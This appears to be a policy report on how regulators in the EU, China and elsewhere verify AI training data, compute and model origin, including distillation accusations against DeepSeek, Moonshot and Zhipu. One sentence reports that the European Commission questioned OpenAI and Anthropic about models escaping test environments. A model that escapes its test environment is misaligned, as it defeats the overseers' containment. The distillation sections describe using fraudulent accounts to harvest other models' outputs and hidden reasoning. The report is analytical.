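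Sources differ on what happens to a company that does not reply. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. The Mondaq article and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, both treat ignoring a request as an offence in itself. On either account, the Commission can eventually fine a company that keeps refusing.

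The follow-up reported so far concerns safety. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first safety questions and that the AI Office was studying the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though providers must report them. Reports of these exchanges do not mention what the 30 companies said about their training data.

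### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office receives a good deal of information about a training run, nearly all of it from the provider.

| Fact about the training | What the provider discloses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Large datasets and the most-scraped domains | The public |
| Data selection | Origins of the data and filtering methods | The AI Office, on request |
| Training compute | An estimate, with notification above 10^25 FLOP | The AI Office |
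| Model ancestry | The base model and the models that generated synthetic data | The public |
| Origin of the chips | Nothing | Nobody |

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Officials could use this power to check the disclosed compute by asking for cloud invoices and chip-hours and comparing the hardware and architecture estimates themselves.

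For data, officials could ask for an inventory of files and check whether it agreed with the published summary, but the developer could have left the same dataset out of both. The Act also discourages officials from going much further. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether the provider has a copyright policy and a summary, without assessing the training data work by work.

If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access through a programming interface or to source code. This access is useful for finding out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but much less useful for finding out what it was trained on. A model that recites a whole chapter of a novel has almost certainly seen it, but one that refuses may have seen it too. Companies that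 sign the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice promise to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing copyrighted works, and keeping that promise also removes some of the most obvious evidence of what they copied. Training code would show how a program reads data, but it wouldn't prove which files the developer gave it.

After an evaluation, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it, or recall it. These powers are strong if the provider runs the model on its own servers, but much weaker once the weights are public.

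The AI Office also has limited staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. These environments should make it less dependent on providers' safety results, but they would not help much with training data.

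In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

For now, the best evidence that a summary is false would probably come from an insider. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for complaints.

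### EU copyright rules for training done abroad

The copyright policy is the most disputed of these duties. Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy works for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. According to Recital 106, any provider on the EU market should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place.

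In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) give the example of an American company that trains on a pirate website operated in Ukraine and then cannot sell its services in the EU. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, so they overstate the rule when they say foreign companies must follow it. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's copyright duty another way.

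Critics can object that this applies EU copyright law outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so American law decides whether a company may copy a French newspaper's website onto a server in California. An American court might find the copying lawful even though the newspaper had reserved its rights, and the EU could still fine the company for having no policy against it. The Act's wording partly supports the critics. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and if that law does not govern copying in California, perhaps the policy need not cover it. Only a recital clearly addresses foreign training, and a recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

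The reply is that the duty binds only companies that choose to enter the EU market. The Act does not turn the copying in California into an infringement or give the newspaper a claim for damages. It sets a condition for doing business in Europe, as the EU does for many imported products. Without it, a developer could avoid the European rules by training in a more permissive country and then compete in Europe against companies that had followed them. Recital 106 gives this as its reason. (Whether trade law allows a condition on how a product was made is a separate question.)

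The reply is good in principle, but the choice is harder than it suggests. A developer cannot remove a newspaper's articles from a finished model the way a carmaker can fit a different part to the cars it sends to Europe, and training a second model for Europe would cost about as much as training the first. The developer must either respect European reservations in a model it will sell everywhere or leave the EU market. If it stays, Americans would be using a model shaped partly by EU copyright rules.

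The burden is probably lighter in practice, because the Act requires a policy and the AI Office does not check individual works. Kyrychenko and colleagues find that no system monitors training data for copyright compliance as developers use it, so enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem afterwards. This is convenient for foreign developers, but it undermines the argument about fair competition, because a European company that leaves out every reserved work cannot know whether its American competitor did the same.

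## China: sampling the training data before a public launch

China goes further than the EU in requiring somebody to check a random sample of the training data before a company launches a generative AI service to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require an assessment before launch, and two later technical documents set the sample size and the pass rate. The check is mainly for content that Chinese law prohibits or discourages, from pornography to calls to overthrow the socialist system.

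### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A foreign company that serves this public must follow the same rules as a Chinese one, so the Measures act as a condition on import. They place no condition on export, because a Chinese developer that offers its model only abroad is exempt. Research and purely internal use are also exempt.

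Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models (general models on which others build) from lawful sources. They must also respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This category is vague, but *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies, lists chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants among the products it may cover.

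The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The press usually describes a filing as an approval, and companies wait for it before they launch.

### The numbers in the data test

TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first detailed test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, though it is meant to support the filing process.

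Under both documents, a provider must sample each data source before collecting from it, and may not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection the provider samples again, and may not train on a source that exceeds the same limit. The provider then filters everything that remains. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes an October 2023 draft that would have blacklisted sources over the 5% limit.

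People then check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the collection, using keywords and classification models, and at least 98% of that portion must be clean.

In 2025, the national standard kept these figures but moved them from the main text, where TC260 had put them, to an appendix marked "for reference". The appendix also specifies a separate sample for each type of data, so a developer that trains on text and images needs two samples of 4,000. The 5% limit on sources is still in the main text.

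Neither document sets a minimum sample for a single source. A provider that checked 20 pages of a website could find one bad page and still be within the 5% limit. A site with 10% bad pages would pass such a check about 39% of the time. The definition of a source also gives providers leeway, since it can mean either a website or a whole open-source dataset. For example, a dataset might contain the text of 1,000 equally large websites, 40 of them entirely illegal. It would pass as a single source because only 4% of it is bad, but a provider collecting directly from the websites would have to exclude those 40.

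The provider must also keep records of where the data came from, which the 2025 appendix suggests checking as follows.

| Origin of the data | Record to keep | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Licence or other authorisation | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Collected by the provider | Collection records, such as time and source | At least 1,000 items, plus a search of 100 for material whose owner had forbidden collection |
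| Bought from others | Contract, and the seller's assurances and evidence about the source, quality and safety | At least 10% of the transactions |
| Users' inputs | The user's authorisation | At least 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 items |

These records are more useful than reading the data for some questions, such as whether it contains prohibited infringements of intellectual property. A reader can recognise pornography, but usually cannot tell from a paragraph whether the developer had permission to copy it.

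Neither document has a provision on how much computing the training used. In 2024, TC260 asked providers to assess the supply chain of their chips, mainly to see whether supplies would continue, but the national standard has no such clause.

### What 4,000 items can show

A pass rate of 96% allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. If exactly 160 fail, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

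The clean share of the whole collection is then probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. The size of the collection hardly matters, so a sample of 4,000 items gives about as precise an estimate for ten billion documents as for ten million. This assumes that the provider drew the sample at random and that the readers judged every item correctly.

A sample of this size separates good collections from bad ones quite sharply, as the chances of passing show.

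| Bad items in the whole collection | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

But 4% of a frontier model's training data is a lot of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about 620 billion tokens, equivalent to several million books.

The sample is also nearly useless for finding rare items. If one document in a million explains how to make a nerve agent, a collection of a billion documents contains a thousand of them, but the sample of 4,000 has only about a 0.4% chance of including any. If the sample included none, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence only that such documents made up less than about 0.075% of the collection, or 750,000 documents. If one did appear, it would count as just one of the 160 failures allowed.

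The software check would cover far more of the same collection, at least 100 million documents, including about 100 of the thousand on nerve agents. It might still miss those 100, because it finds only what its keywords and classifiers recognise. If a provider uses the same software to filter the data and then to test it, the test will miss whatever the filter missed. Even if the software flagged all 100, the collection would still pass, because the 98% threshold allows two million failures.

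Sampling cannot detect data that the developer left out of the collection it showed the assessor, and neither document requires proof that this collection is the one used to train the model.

### Who draws the sample and what the regulator sees

Under TC260's 2024 rules, the provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. One person could sign for two of these roles. The provider submitted the report with its filing and included supporting evidence for each requirement.

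A provider that failed a requirement could still file by reporting that it met the requirements only in part, explaining why, and describing an equally effective measure or a plan to improve. The 2024 document did not specify how far the regulator should accept such a report. The national standard has no rules on signatures or on who does the assessment, but its stated purpose includes serving as a reference for the authorities and outside assessors as well as for providers.

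The regulator therefore mostly sees a report about the data. Under Article 19 of the Measures, officials inspecting a provider can require it to explain the sources, types and labelling of its training data, and to give them technical and data support. That support could include access to the data itself, but the filing rules do not require officials to draw their own sample. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

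Self-assessment weakens the sampling test because a provider could keep drawing new samples until one passes. A collection with 4.5% bad items has only a 7% chance of passing once, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Neither document requires the provider to report how many samples it drew.

The public learns very little about the training data, because lists of filed services do not describe it. The EU's published summaries at least name some of the sources.

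### Foreign and unfiled models

According to Sabio, a company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model needs a full filing. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed can register with a local office instead. Once live, the application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, as the Cyberspace Administration of China reminds providers in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). This is a simple form of ancestry disclosure, since users can see which filed model an application depends on.

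An application that calls an unfiled foreign model cannot use the simpler route. In 2024 TC260 said that a service built on another company's foundation model had to use a filed one. The national standard dropped that clause, but a Chinese company that wanted to file a fine-tuned version of Llama as its own service would have trouble sampling the training data. The standard counts pre-training data as training data, and the company does not have Meta's collection, so it cannot draw 4,000 items from it. It is unclear what the regulator would accept instead.

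If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice could mean blocking it. These measures do not require the provider to be in China or to cooperate.

Foreign companies have completed filings, though apparently not for a foreign frontier model. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary filed the iPhone version of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】阿里千問據報將接入Apple智能，國行蘋果AI功能已完成備案* (2026). A week later, the CAC announced seven filed services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports.

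Accounts differ on whose model Apple filed. The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* describes the system as powered by Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple says its own models drive the features, and that users can choose to send some requests to Qwen. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Apple trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support. The filing therefore probably covers a foreign company's model made for the Chinese market. Training a separate model for one country costs much less when the model is small enough to run on a phone.

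Apple first released these features in the United States in autumn 2024. It began a trial for Chinese developers on 4 November 2026 and planned a public release for December. CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* quotes an analyst who attributes the delay to compliance costs. Training data was only one possible source of those costs. China also requires local data centres, and the industry ministry separately approved Alibaba's models for Apple's phones.

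Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have banned Chinese users or restricted their access, and CNA considers them unlikely to get clearance. Their absence from the register therefore does not show whether their training data would pass.

The register grew quickly in 2026. At the end of 2025 it held 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. These are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. The 497 services added in those ten months exceeded the 446 added in all of 2025. At that rate officials would have to examine about 50 new services a month, which makes a thorough check of each training set unlikely.

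### Is this a good model for a border test?

China has the most concrete data test of the three regimes because only China sets a sample size and a pass rate for the training data. The American rule required a count of operations, and the EU requires a description of sources. China's manual check also takes little labor. At two minutes per document, one person could read 4,000 text documents in a little over three weeks.

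Critics can object that the test serves censorship. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of a companion standard on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering descriptions of China. The national standard also prohibits content that harms the national image.

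Another government could use the same method with its own list of prohibited content, but it would gain less than it might expect. A percentage test suits content that does harm in large quantities, as political material may well do. The test is bad at finding rare items, which is what a government worried about weapons instructions or a few stolen books would need.

The CAC may not need the data test for its own purposes. The same standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks, and requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Officials can repeat those tests on a live service without seeing any training data. The records of licences, purchases and collection would be more useful to a foreign authority, because testing a model's answers rarely shows where its developer got the data.

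Relying on self-assessment is the more serious problem for anyone who wants proof. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard that companies use to test themselves. CSET's translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard also doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

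The CAC could send an official to draw the 4,000 items from the developer's full collection. That would stop a developer from redrawing the sample until it passed, though the official would still have to trust that the collection was complete.

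## DeepSeek and Kimi: foreign open-weight models whose training is disputed

A developer that publishes its weights can gain users in a country without dealing with that country's government. Several Chinese companies release their best models this way. American officials and companies accuse them of training on the outputs of American models, and accuse one of using restricted chips. The best-known cases involve DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models and trades as Z.ai outside China). If the developer does not cooperate, an importing state has only the weights, whatever the developer has published about them, and the accusers' evidence.

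### Checking DeepSeek's compute figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek claimed that it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the full training run took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

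The 6ND formula gives the computation that the tokens required:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. If it had the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, about 990 trillion operations per second, the most that the declared chip-hours could have produced is:

(2.788 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 operations

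The chips would therefore have run at about 33% of peak on average. The 14.8 trillion tokens were for pre-training alone, which took only 2.664 million of the hours, so a more accurate figure is about 35%. The European Commission's worked example assumes 50%, so DeepSeek's claim does not depend on unusual efficiency.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips of this generation process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The same run used only about 17% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. An inspector who did not know the precision would be unsure by a factor of two about how much training the declared hours allowed. With every chip at full speed, those hours would fall just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, but could reach almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. In practice no large run gets near full speed, so if the declared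 hours are right, DeepSeek-V3 was probably below the threshold.

An outsider can count the parameters in the published file and work out how many are active, but the number of tokens and the number of hours come only from DeepSeek. If the company had used twice as many of both, it could have halved both figures and the implied utilisation would still have been 33%. The other published numbers are also consistent. DeepSeek reported a cluster of 2,048 chips and a pre-training run of less than two months, and 2,048 chips supply 2.664 million hours in 54 days. But a developer that falsified its figures carefully would have made them agree too. The utilisation check would catch only a careless falsification, such as a claim of fewer than about 920,000 hours, which would put the chips above their 16-bit peak.

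### What the chip-hours leave out

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from examples generated by one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the cost table omits both training that model and generating the examples. Under the Commission's approach, training R1 would not count towards V3's total, but generating the examples would count if DeepSeek kept them private.

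The calculation also cannot be used to determine which chips DeepSeek used. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 in China but not the H100, and the two chips have about the same peak speed for this kind of work, so the result is about the same for either one.

The $5.6 million figure is also uninformative about the data, because adding a few billion tokens of another company's model outputs would hardly change the total. US agencies call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data they allege DeepSeek took from American models. That is a reasonable complaint about the accounts if DeepSeek took the data, but only other evidence can show whether it did.

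### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

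The numbers grew a great deal over the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The figures below for DeepSeek and Zhipu come from a news account of the same findings, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
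| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign, which it dates from the first week of July 2026. The operators sought the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and says OpenAI found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts when it looked further. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI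 had offered no hard evidence for the link.

The US government has made the most specific claim about a single model. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5, the Anthropic model that Commerce had briefly restricted in June (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allege that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's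 *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. That statement does not rule out the use of Claude's outputs, since a model with an original architecture can still be trained on another model's outputs.

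### Evidence in the accuser's logs

Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from its own access logs, which record each account's prompts and Claude's responses. To use these logs to establish how a model was trained, an investigator has to show that a particular company controlled the accounts, kept the responses, and trained that model on them.

The first step is hard because the companies reach Claude through resellers that hide where the requests come from. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A foreign authority would need to see the logs to judge how well Anthropic had separated the companies' requests.

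The second step is easier in some cases than in others. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of saving some of the exchanges and extracting Claude's hidden reasoning from them. That reasoning is useful for training a model but not to a customer waiting for an answer. Without the saving and extraction, Moonshot's conduct might have been just a dishonest way to give customers a better product.

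The third step is the weakest, as K3's case shows. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between 1 July, when Fable became available, and 16 July, when Moonshot previewed K3. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, before Anthropic disabled it. Collecting enough answers in that time looks feasible, since Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. But a frontier pre-training run takes months, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

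Anthropic's published findings do not support the Fable claim either. Its account of Moonshot describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and does not mention Fable. Anthropic found only one distillation case involving Fable or its Mythos-class models. That case may be Zhipu's, because Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to distill Fable but soon gave up. The White House may have intelligence that it has not released. OpenAI's evidence does not help with K3 either, because the activity it counted peaked more than a week after the preview.

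The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI has errors or ambiguities that an importing state would want cleared up. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released either model. The agencies may have had later versions in mind. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so anyone can use it without a fake account. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and capabilities but give no logs, documents or test results.

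### Evidence in the model

The importing state has K3 itself and could, in principle, search it for traces of Claude. Comparing the two models' weights would not help, even if Anthropic agreed to it, because distillation copies a model's answers, not its weights. The state could compare how the two models write and reason, but a resemblance might have an innocent explanation, since the public web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

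Nobody in the US government has published a test of this kind on K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

The logs are fairly good evidence that several Chinese companies harvested American models' outputs on a large scale. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, but Anthropic's account is detailed, and hidden reasoning is an odd thing to collect for any purpose except training. The evidence that K3 in particular owes its abilities to Fable is much weaker, and an authority deciding whether to admit K3 would need evidence of that kind.

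A rule against unauthorised distillation could also exclude American models. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training, which is better evidence than anyone has published about K3.

### The accusation about chips

Kratsios also suggested that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from export to China, and accessed them through Thailand to train its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

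This cannot be settled from K3's weights, and most of the purchase and data-centre records that could settle it would be in Thailand. The legal question is also unclear. A Chinese company that secretly bought the servers would be in a different position from one that rented time on them, particularly before the November 2026 rule on chips for foreign data centres.

### American measures against the models

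Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House threatened sanctions after the accusation against Moonshot. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relies on Axios's reporting from unnamed sources, describes several other measures that officials have considered since 2025. The Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025 to keep Chinese open models out of domestic supply chains, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The release of K3 and staff changes in the White House then strengthened the supporters of restrictions.

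| Measure | Status | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Chinese AI companies | Threatened | The company's conduct, including distillation |
| Supply-chain rules | Drafted in 2025, then blocked | Chinese origin |
| Security duties and liability for American hosts | Considered | Hosting a Chinese model |
| Procurement rules | Reported as part of a gradual approach | Probably Chinese origin or security |
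| Advisory to American AI companies | Issued in September 2026 | Suspicious use of American models |
| Licences for chips in foreign data centres | In force since November 2026 | The customer's headquarters and computing power |

Only the sanctions threat depends on how a company trained its model, and the government would act against the company based on its own intelligence. Moonshot would not get K3 admitted by producing its training records. In the advisory, the agencies recommend that American AI companies verify their customers' identities, watch for accounts that run day and night, and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers.

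Using origin as the trigger is understandable, because an official can confirm in minutes that Moonshot is based in Beijing and might never establish what was in K3's training data. But a rule based on origin treats Chinese developers the same whether they distilled a great deal or nothing, so it gives them no reason to keep honest records.

### Delays after the November chip rule

A state may have more influence over a foreign model while the developer is still training it. A Reuters report from late November 2026, carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who expect the new chip rule and American companies' defences against distillation to slow Chinese developers. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source expected the chip rule to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model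 about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations thought the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

The rule cannot have originally caused Zhipu's delay, because GLM-5.5 had already been held up, partly by the defences against distillation, when the rule took effect on 19 November. The rest of the reported delay is a forecast. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get any permission they need to continue, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

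Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mostly slow post-training, so their effect comes sooner, while a shortage of chips would mostly hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, the delays are indirect evidence about training, because a developer that slows down when it loses access to Claude was probably relying on it. But the evidence about Zhipu comes from one anonymous source, who said the defences were only part of the reason for its delay.

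The effects will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. Chan expects the real benchmark to be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Developers will then have a reason to advertise that they used no American chips, another negative claim that outsiders cannot confirm from the weights.

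### Why published weights defeat a border condition

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Sending them across a border would take under 40 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Once copies exist in a country, refusing the model entry has little effect, because anyone with the file can pass it on or rename it without Moonshot's permission.

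The authority would also have had only five days, because Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July and Moonshot had scheduled the release of the full weights for 27 July. The agencies' advisory did not appear until September. No verification procedure that depends on foreign records could finish in five days, and a state could not have made Moonshot wait unless the company had something to lose in that state.

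Semafor's technology editor concludes that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their own defences. The editor is right that borders can't stop the model's file, but using a very large model is harder to hide than copying it. Just holding K3's weights in memory at one byte per parameter would take at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most companies that want to use it will rent access from someone who has the hardware. This argument is weaker for small models, which can run on an ordinary computer.

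### Where a condition could still apply

A government could start with hosting firms, by barring cloud companies from offering a model unless its developer had declared how it was trained. The host could confirm that it was running the published file, but it would know no more about the training than anyone else, so the rule would effectively ban any model whose developer refused to answer. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warns in remarks quoted by The Decoder that scaring large cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive startups to less reputable providers. Some of those providers would be abroad, where the importing state has even less control.

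As a buyer, a government has more freedom. It can decline a product because the supplier's evidence is incomplete, without proving wrongdoing. It could require suppliers to name the model their product is built on and hand over whatever documentation exists, with contract penalties for false answers. For DeepSeek-V3, a supplier could pass on the token count and chip-hours, and the government would have to decide whether to accept unverified figures. The rule would cover only public purchases, though other buyers might copy it.

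Banks, hospitals and power companies already answer to supervisors who can inspect them, and a supervisor could ask which models they use and what they know about the training. Ball expects that the government need only create enough regulatory risk for such companies to avoid Chinese models on their own. That would be easy to administer, but if the risk is vague, a foreign developer can't know how to comply. With a written condition, Moonshot would at least know what evidence could get K3 back into those markets.

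Any of these restrictions would have drawbacks for the importing country. American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper and nearly as capable. The Decoder points out that keeping these models out would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. The platform Hugging Face claims that open models can outperform commercial ones at defending against cyberattacks.

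Each restriction also relies on intermediaries being honest about what they sell. A startup could fine-tune K3, rename it and sell it to a bank as its own work. The bank might then repeat that description to its supervisor in good faith. To catch this, the supervisor would need a way to recognise K3 from the weights of the renamed model.

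## South Korea's from-scratch test, and what a finished model reveals about its training

In January 2026 a South Korean startup accused another of passing off a Chinese model as its own. The government was funding a national AI model and required the competing teams to train theirs independently. The accuser could examine only the published weights, and apologised within three days. Two weeks later the government removed a much larger company from the programme for using components trained by others, which the company had disclosed in its technical report.

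### What the ministry required

Five teams entered the first round, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. According to 주간경향's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은*, the call for applications defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training. Fine-tuned foreign models did not qualify, and an independent model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies.

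Koreans called this the "from scratch" requirement. In machine learning, the phrase usually means training began from random weights. The ministry also expected teams to develop their own architecture, data and training process, though it let them use open-source tools.

Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Their assessment counted for 35 of the 100 points, and benchmarks and users' ratings made up the rest. The model's independence was a separate condition, so a team could score well and still fail.

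### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage's model card describes *Solar Open* as a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained "entirely from scratch" on 19.7 trillion tokens. On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a published model from Zhipu.

Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a model to keep them in a workable range. Both models have 4,096 of these weights at each point where the rescaling happens. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he reported a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, but his company's later analysis gives the original figure as 0.99.

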